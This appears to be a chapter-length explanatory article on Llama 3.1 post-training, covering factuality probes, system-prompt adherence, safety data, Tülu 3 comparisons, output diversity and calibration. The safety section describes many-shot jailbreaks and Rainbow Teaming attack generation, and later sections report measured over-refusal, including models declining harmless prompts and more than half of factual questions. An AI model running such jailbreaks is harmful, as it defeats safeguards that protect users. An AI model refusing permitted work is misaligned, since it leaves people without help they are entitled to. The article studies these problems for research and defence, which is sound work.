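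*NoLiMa* (2025) tested the 405B on questions that share almost no words with the sentence that answers them. For example, the text might mention that Mara keeps a saguaro by the window, and the question might ask who owns a desert plant. The model has to know that a saguaro is a cactus and that cacti grow in deserts. The 405B's usable context was only about 2,000 tokens, and its score fell to 38.0% at 32,000 tokens.

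## Training data for factuality, system prompts and safety

Meta wanted Llama 3.1 to answer a factual question if it had learned the fact and to decline otherwise. Running a program can expose bugs but can't test this kind of knowledge, so Meta checked the model's answers against its pre-training data.

### A probe for what the model knows

Meta generated this training data in six steps. In an invented example, the pre-training data contain a local history article about Ada Fenwick, who opened a cactus nursery in 1931.

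1. Meta extracts the passage about the nursery.
2. Llama 3 reads it and writes a factual question: "In what year did Ada Fenwick open her cactus nursery?"
3. Llama 3 answers the question several times from memory. It gives 1924, 1938, 1946 and 1919.
4. Llama 3 grades the answers against the passage. All four are wrong.
5. Llama 3 grades how informative the answers are. All four name a specific year, so they count as informative.
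6. Since the answers are consistently informative and wrong, Llama 3 writes a refusal, such as "I don't know when she opened it." This becomes training data.

The informativeness grade distinguishes confident mistakes from admissions of uncertainty. An answer such as "I'm not sure" also fails to match the passage, but it doesn't need correcting.

| Four sampled answers | Refusal written? |
|---|---|
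| 1931 every time | No, the model knows the answer |
| Four different wrong years | Yes |
| "I'm not sure" every time | No, the model already declines |
| 1931 twice, wrong years twice | No, the answers aren't consistently wrong |

The number of samples matters because a model may recall a fact only some of the time. If it gets the year right in 30% of attempts, four samples will all be wrong 24% of the time (0.7⁴), and the probe will then train it to refuse a question it can sometimes answer. With 16 samples, this happens only 0.3% of the time. The Llama Team didn't report how many samples it drew.

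The probe also relies on the passage being true. Meta acknowledged that pre-training data can be contradictory or wrong, and collected a limited set of labeled examples on sensitive topics where such errors are common.

### Why Meta didn't teach the missing facts

Meta did not train the model to answer "1931" because it followed the principle that post-training should teach a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. It cited an experiment on what happens when post-training does add knowledge.

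In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted factual questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked the model each question 170 times and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

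The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on the test questions fell as it did so. If *K* and *U* are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, its test accuracy in percent was roughly

$$36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

When half the training examples were known to the model and half were unknown, the model scored 40.6% after learning only the known ones and 36.4% after learning the unknown ones as well. Stopping training early avoided most of this drop.

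Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", which is close to what Meta did. With early stopping, the model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, compared with 43.0% when it answered everything. Out of 100 questions, wrong answers fell from 57 to about 22, but right answers fell from 43 to about 36, so the model refused some questions it could have answered.

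This test used one model and short questions, but later work supports the main result. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. In their main experiment, learning new facts lowered accuracy on previously known facts by about 15 percentage points, while training only on known facts caused no such drop.

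Kaplan and colleagues disagree with Gekhman and colleagues, who thought the model was learning a habit of answering without knowledge. If that were so, any new fact should do damage. But when Kaplan and colleagues taught a model up to a million facts about random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, whereas facts about invented names that resembled real ones did increasing harm. Learning that a made-up city is in Greece seems to disturb what the model has stored about real cities such as Milan.

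Fine-tuning can also add facts more safely than Meta's principle suggests. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for moving away from the predictions of a frozen, lightly trained copy of itself. The model learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty, and its loss of old ones shrank from 15 points to about 2. Meta didn't report using such a penalty in SFT.

Ordinary instruction data are harder to sort, because one answer can contain many facts. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split answers into separate claims, tested whether a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model could recall each one, and removed the claims it couldn't recall. After the model was trained on the edited answers, sources supported 56% of the claims in its biographies, up from 36%. But it declined to write 252 of 500 biographies, up from 4, and the total number of supported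 claims fell by half. In a further test with a fixed number of refusals in the training data, the supported share was 52% when the model knew all the factual claims in that data, but about 39% when it knew half or none of them.

Training a model on its own answers didn't solve the problem in their experiments, because those answers also contained invented claims. Training the 8B model on answers from the larger 405B could teach it to guess, because those answers may mention facts the 8B never learned. The Llama Team didn't say whether it ran the probe separately for each model size.

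### How often the models declined to answer

Meta published no test of the probe's effect, but researchers at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology later measured the behavior it targets. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages, which the models had presumably seen in training. They also asked about invented things, such as species and shops. The share of wrong answers below is calculated from their published rates.

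| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Accepted an invented thing as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 42.3% |

The Llama 3.1 models were very cautious. When the 405B answered, it was wrong 27% of the time, the lowest rate of the 13 models tested. But it declined more than half of the questions, and GPT-4o gave many more right answers. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, the 405B outscores GPT-4o only if each wrong answer loses more than about two thirds of a point. Declining this often may be sensible for medical questions but not for trivia.

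One would expect the probe to produce this behavior, but other parts of post-training could also have contributed. Llama 3.3 was much less cautious. It answered far more questions than Llama 3.1 70B and got more of them right, but it also gave more than twice as many wrong answers. Meta hasn't explained the change.

### Instructions that last a whole conversation

Developers use system prompts to set an assistant's persona, tone, format or length limit. To improve how well Llama 3.1 followed them, Meta asked annotators to write their own system prompts, chat with the models and judge whether the answers kept following the instructions throughout the conversation. Meta collected these comparisons as part of the general English data.

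Meta's published example of a system prompt describes a cheerful meal planner for a family of seven. The assistant must plan two or three days at a time, assume three if the user doesn't specify, and reuse leftovers on the second day. It must ask whether the family approves of the plan and provide a grocery list only after they do. Weekday meals should be quick, while weekend meals can be more elaborate.

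Some of these rules don't apply until several turns into the conversation, so an annotator who read only the first answer couldn't check them. Small lapses also add up, since a model that follows its instructions in 95% of turns, independently each time, gets through ten turns without a mistake only about 60% of the time.

Meta used the comparisons at every stage of the loop: reward modeling, rejection sampling, SFT and DPO. It didn't report how many comparisons it collected or how much they improved the models.

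### Two ways to get safety wrong

Meta measured safety with two rates. The violation rate is the share of responses that break its safety policy, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses even though a safe, helpful answer is possible. The two rates need to be read together, because a model that refuses everything has a violation rate of 0% and a false refusal rate of 100%.

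The training data therefore paired adversarial prompts with borderline ones. An adversarial prompt is an attempt to get a harmful answer, either directly or with a jailbreak, which is a trick for getting around safety training. A borderline prompt looks similar, but the model should answer it. For example, "Which houseplant could I use to poison my roommate?" is adversarial, while "Which of my houseplants could poison my cat?" is borderline.

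Meta mixed adversarial and borderline examples into SFT along with its helpfulness data, using a higher proportion of borderline examples in the more difficult risk areas. People wrote most of the safety data, but Meta found errors and inconsistencies in it, especially where the policy was subtle, and built AI tools to help check it. Meta concluded that the quality of the data mattered more than the quantity. Models generated further adversarial prompts, partly with Rainbow Teaming, a method that searches for attacks that differ along several dimensions. Meta also wrote a guideline for the tone of refusals and rewrote older examples to match.

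The 8B model needed a larger share of safety data than the 70B to reach comparable safety. Meta also found that larger models were better at distinguishing adversarial prompts from borderline ones.

A simplified example shows why this ability matters. Suppose the assistant gives each prompt a danger score and refuses those above a cutoff. The scores of adversarial and borderline prompts each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the cutoff lets 5% of adversarial prompts through. The assistant then refuses 9% of borderline prompts if the two averages are 3 apart, and 36% if they are 2 apart. More safety data can make a small model stricter, but it will refuse more harmless prompts unless it also gets better at separating the two groups.

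The Llama Team didn't publish the proportions it chose, and the SFT mix it did publish leaves out safety data.

### Why very different answers made better pairs

Meta also added adversarial and borderline prompts to its DPO data and again adjusted the mix for each model size. It found DPO particularly effective when the chosen and rejected answers were nearly orthogonal in an embedding space, meaning their cosine similarity was close to 0. Two refusals that differ only in politeness would score close to 1, while a refusal and instructions for poisoning someone would score much lower.

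One reason may be that when the chosen and rejected answers are very different, lowering the probability of the rejected one is less likely to lower the probability of the chosen one too. An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests this, because DPO on pairs in which both answers were refusals made a model refuse less.

Labeling errors are another possible explanation. *REAL* (2024) reports that DPO aligned models of up to 7 billion parameters better when the paired answers were dissimilar, and that labels on very similar pairs were more often unreliable. However, *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit of contrasting pairs to the higher quality of the chosen answers, and finds that the quality of the rejected answers matters much less. Meta gave no figures for its finding, so we can't tell whether the distance itself helped or whether the chosen answers in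 its most distant pairs were simply better.

### Other languages and long prompts

Safety training in English didn't carry over well to other languages, partly because what counts as harmful can depend on local context, so Meta had to collect safety data for each language. Some languages benefited from safety data in other languages, while others needed more of their own. Meta added adversarial and borderline examples gradually, tracking the rates of unsafe responses and false refusals.

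The longer context window also made the model vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaks, in which an attacker fills the prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, then adds a new request. Meta fine-tuned the model on conversations that contained such examples but ended with a safe answer. Meta reported that this largely neutralized attacks with up to 256 examples and barely affected the rate of false refusals.

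### Refusals outside Meta's own tests

Meta tested safety on internal benchmarks, with more than 4,000 prompts per capability or language, and didn't name the competitors it compared Llama 3.1 with. Outsiders therefore can't reproduce the results behind its claim that Llama 3.1 combined competitive violation rates with few false refusals. Some of the results also include Llama Guard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers.

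Independent tests partly support this. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to rewrite harmful prompts into safe ones that still sounded suspicious, and three other models to filter out any that remained harmful. The table shows results for about 1,000 especially hard safe prompts and 600 toxic ones.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Toxic prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
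| April release, 70B | 38% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6% | 21% |

Llama 2 70B had refused 96% of the safe prompts. Across the 32 models that Cui and colleagues tested, those that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more safe ones too, and Llama 3.1's improvement partly followed this pattern. Its 70B model refused far fewer safe prompts than the April 70B but answered more toxic ones. The 405B also refused far fewer safe prompts than the April 70B, while answering about as many toxic ones.

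The test probably exaggerates the progress, because Cui and colleagues chose the difficult prompts from those that several leading models had refused. This makes the models used for the selection look worse, and they may have included the April 70B.

Refusal rates also vary greatly with the prompts. *FalseReject* (2025) compares models on five sets of safe prompts. The 405B refused 5% to 42% of the prompts, depending on the set, and the 8B refused 4% to 48%. The 8B refused much more often than the 405B on the difficult *OR-Bench* prompts, but less often on two of these five sets.

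## What the released models show about the recipe

In Meta's broadest test of the finished 405B model, people compared its answers with those of other models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes about 7,000 prompts, roughly 60% of them hard, 30% medium and 10% easy. The prompts tested English, reasoning and coding through single questions and conversations of 2 to 11 turns, and Hindi, Spanish and Portuguese through single questions only. The teams that built the models couldn't see the prompts, so they couldn't tune the models to the test.

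Annotators compared answers from two models on a seven-point scale, with "about the same" in the middle and "slightly better", "better" and "much better" on either side. The 405B was roughly level with the January 2024 version of GPT-4, and nearly all the differences were within the margin of error. It was level with GPT-4o in English and had mixed results elsewhere. It beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English, matched it in the other three languages, and trailed it in coding and reasoning.

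Only "better" and "much better" counted as wins, so the win counts can miss a small, consistent advantage. Suppose that in 100 comparisons each model wins 15 times, model A is slightly better 50 times, model B is slightly better 10 times, and the other 10 are ties. Each model then has 15 wins, although annotators favored A 65 times and B 25 times.

Meta also noted that tone, structure and verbosity strongly influenced the ratings, and that it was optimizing for these qualities in post-training. A good result could therefore reflect better presentation as well as better content.

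### General benchmarks and the problem of credit

These are Meta's scores from July 2024. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and MMLU-Pro offers ten options per question instead of four. In both tests, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Benchmark | 8B | 70B | 405B | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 85.4 | 88.7 | 88.3 |
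| MMLU-Pro | 48.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 | 64.8 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| IFEval | 80.4 | 87.5 | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

IFEval has only about 500 instructions, so a score near 88% has a margin of error of almost three points. The 405B's lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet on that test is therefore weak evidence that it follows instructions better.

It is hard to tell how much of this performance came from post-training. Comparing Llama 3.1 with Llama 2 doesn't help, because Meta also pre-trained Llama 3.1 on about eight times as much text. Comparing each model before and after post-training is more informative, but pre-training can produce similar gains. In one experiment, Meta added the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the last phase of the 8B's pre-training, and its scores on held-out problems rose by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH. Meta left those sets out of the released models' pre-training. It also published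 no model that skipped a round or a stage of post-training.

### Tülu 3: another recipe on the same base models

The best outside test of the recipe keeps the base model fixed and changes only the post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI post-trained the Llama 3.1 base models in all three sizes. The institute published the data, the code and the checkpoint from each stage, and compared its models with Meta's own post-trained versions, called Instruct models.

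Tülu 3 went through three training stages once, where Meta repeated its loop six times.

1. **SFT** used about 939,000 prompts from public datasets and from models such as GPT-4o.
2. **DPO** used more than 270,000 preference pairs for the 8B and more than 330,000 for the 70B. Many pairs included an answer from the SFT model, and GPT-4o did the judging instead of people.
3. **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** used PPO, with a program that checked answers in place of a reward model. The prompts were mathematics problems and precise instructions, about 30,000 in all. For the 405B, they came only from MATH.

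The DPO stage divided each answer's log-ratio by its number of tokens, |*y*|, so that long answers didn't dominate the margin:

$$m = \frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}$$

The learning rates for this stage were 20 to 50 times lower than Meta's.

The table shows average scores on 12 tests for the two smaller sizes and 10 for the 405B. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

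| Size | Meta's Instruct | Tülu 3 after SFT | After DPO | Final Tülu 3 | Lead over Meta | Lead without AlpacaEval and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.9 | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| 70B | 74.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 | +2.1 | −0.3 |
| 405B | 79.0 | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | +1.7 | +0.5 |

Tülu 3 had a higher average at every size, but most of its lead came from the chat test AlpacaEval 2 and, at 8B and 70B, from safety. The two recipes were about even on the other tests, so one pass with public and synthetic data was enough to match Meta's six rounds on those skills. However, Tülu 3 could learn from GPT-4o, and it covered less than Llama 3.1. Lambert and colleagues left tool use, long documents and most multilingual work for later.

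They had also used these tests to make design decisions. On seven tests they had set aside, Meta's models averaged higher than Tülu 3, scoring 36.4 against 34.2 at 8B and 51.3 against 47.2 at 70B. The largest gap was in DeepMind Mathematics, where Meta's 70B scored 62.4 and Tülu 3 scored 49.8, partly because Tülu 3 often used mathematical typesetting that the test didn't require. Lambert and colleagues couldn't tell whether Meta had used any of these seven tests during development.

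One of the seven tests casts doubt on IFEval, which Meta had cited in favor of DPO. IFEval uses 25 types of constraint, so Lambert and colleagues wrote a similar test with 52 new ones, such as putting an emoji at the end of every sentence. Meta's 70B model scored 88.0 on IFEval but 34.5 on the new test, and Tülu 3 scored 83.2 and 27.8. Lambert and colleagues suspect that models with high IFEval scores have overfitted to its constraints, though some of the new constraints may be harder.

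The choice of recipe can still make a large difference. Hermes 3, another family built on the same base models, averaged more than five points below Meta's Instruct models at 70B and 405B, though formatting errors explain some of its lowest scores. A later recipe suggests that the base models had room to improve. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports training the 8B base model with GRPO to plan before answering. The resulting model clearly beat Meta's 70B Instruct in the paper's comparison, and prompting the 70B to plan first made its results worse.

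### What each stage added, and what the Tülu team dropped

Tülu 3's intermediate checkpoints provide some of the evidence that Meta's paper lacks. DPO raised the average score by 4.1 points at 8B, 3.6 at 70B and 2.1 at 405B. It most clearly improved chat, raising the 8B model's AlpacaEval score from 12.4 to 33.5. Safety scores fell at all three sizes. At 405B, the MATH score also fell, from 63.4 to 59.9, before reinforcement learning raised it to 67.3. Meta's stages may have contributed in different proportions, because its SFT data had already gone through rejection sampling.

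Lambert and colleagues also tried rejection sampling for Tülu but dropped it because the gains were minimal for the compute it required. They found that a strong judge is vital and that publicly available models often couldn't pick the best answer. Meta had a reward model trained on its own large supply of human comparisons, which may be why the method was worth using for Llama 3. Lambert and colleagues also tried an online version of DPO on mathematics problems, but it brought little or no improvement on GSM8K and lowered the MATH score.

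Their comparison of PPO and DPO partly supports Meta's choice of DPO. With the same prompts and a reward model they hadn't tuned, PPO came close to DPO's average score but took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. But in an earlier series of runs, the settings mattered more than the method. Starting from a checkpoint that scored 55.7, length-normalized DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3 depending on its settings. Standard DPO reached 55.2 and PPO 55.5.

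Reinforcement learning was feasible even at 405B, at least on a small scale. Lambert and colleagues used 256 GPUs, with 16 generating answers and 240 training the model. In each iteration, generation took about 550 seconds and training about 1,500. The MATH score rose by more than five points within 25 steps and was still rising at step 75, when they stopped because they ran out of compute.

### Less variety in the answers

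*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the Llama 3.1 base models with Meta's Instruct models and Tülu 3's checkpoints. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the base models came fairly close to choosing evenly, while Meta's Instruct models answered "7" most of the time.

They also had the models play rock-paper-scissors and hide-and-seek against a program that had access to the probability of each move and could choose the best reply. The table shows the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

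| Model | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Llama 3.1 base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Meta's Instruct | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

In Tülu 3, SFT made the models more predictable and DPO made them more predictable still. DPO may have this effect because its objective can turn a moderate preference into near certainty. If 70% of annotators prefer one answer to another, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward difference of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. With Meta's β of 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's odds of giving the preferred answer rather than the other by *e*^8.5, or nearly 5,000. If the two answers started out equally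 likely, the policy would choose the preferred one over the other more than 99.9% of the time, even though 30% of annotators disagreed. In practice, training stops well short of this optimum but moves the model in the same direction.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and finds that the same sequence of methods affects diversity differently depending on the training data. Results for Tülu 3 therefore can't show which of Meta's stages reduced the diversity of its models' outputs.

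Human preferences may also favor predictable writing. In a small comparison of four-line poems, West and Potts found that the 70B base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics. But people's overall preference correlated with how pleasant a poem was (0.34) and hardly at all with how original it was (−0.08).

A model whose outputs vary less can still give more distinct useful answers. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) sampled 100 answers from each model on each of 22 tasks that had many valid answers. Given only a description of the task, Meta's 8B Instruct averaged 24 different valid answers, compared with 5 or 6 for Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Base models did badly with only a description because fewer than 20% of their answers were valid, but when the prompt included three examples, they produced more distinct valid answers than the Instruct models. *Magic, Madness,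 Heaven, Sin* (2026) cites a similar result for code, where preference-tuned models wrote programs that looked more alike but included more distinct working solutions.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it gives answers a 70% probability. To measure this, researchers sort *N* predictions into bins by confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

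$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

Here *n*_*b* is the number of predictions in bin *b*, and ECE is the expected calibration error. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) calculated ECE on MMLU from each model's probabilities for the four answer options.

| Model | Accuracy, base → Instruct | ECE, base | ECE, Instruct without chat format | ECE, Instruct with chat format |
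|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% → 69.1% | 6.6% | 11.8% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% → 79.3% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% → 83.2% | 4.0% | 11.3% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% → 74.5% | 10.3% | 22.3% | 24.5% |

Post-training made the Llama models more accurate but less well calibrated, and the chat format made calibration worse still. This is partly because the models are more confident in answers that appear as their own. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed an answer in the assistant's message instead of the user's, the 8B model rated it 13 percentage points more likely to be correct, and the 70B model 11 points.

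DPO is a plausible cause of the poor calibration. Suppose option A is correct in 70% of similar questions. The expected SFT loss, −0.7 log *p* − 0.3 log(1 − *p*), is lowest when the model gives A a probability *p* of 70%, but the DPO loss has no such property. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) finds the DPO version of Mistral 7B significantly miscalibrated and the base and SFT versions better calibrated. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) also reports notably poor calibration for the 8B Tülu 3, so the problem isn't limited to Meta's data.

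Sorensen and colleagues got a different result for Llama. On five datasets that mostly involved predicting people's choices and judgments, Meta's 8B Instruct was better calibrated than its base model on four. The Gemma and Qwen Instruct models were worse calibrated than their base models on all five. The prompts contained examples of earlier choices, and the researchers used whichever prompt format worked best for each Instruct model. Whether post-training harms Llama's calibration therefore seems to depend on the task and the prompt.

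### Adapting to examples and to other views

Meta trained Llama 3.1 to follow system prompts and called this steerability. Sorensen and colleagues studied a different kind, in which a model infers from examples how a particular person or process behaves. For instance, it might be given someone's answers to 20 survey questions and then predict the next answer.

Post-training weakened this ability, though less in Llama than in the other two families. On the multiple-choice tasks, the Gemma and Qwen Instruct models predicted worse than their base models in all 50 comparisons. Llama's 8B Instruct model did worse than its base model in 11 comparisons, about the same in 11 and better in 3. When the task was to reproduce a distribution, such as the spread of opinions in a survey, its probabilities were also further from the target than the base model's on six of seven datasets.

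In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models, including Llama 3.1, to study how such a loss can arise. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one more individualist and one more collectivist, and trained each model to favor one side. With SFT, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, and after more training they often chose it even when the prompt told them to answer from the opposite view.

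In most of these failures, the model also couldn't identify which answer expressed the view in the prompt. Further training on this identification task alone restored much of the lost steerability and left the model's usual preference mostly intact. Dierking and colleagues deliberately used one-sided data, so the experiment shows what post-training can do to a Llama 3.1 model but doesn't establish the effect of Meta's much more varied data.
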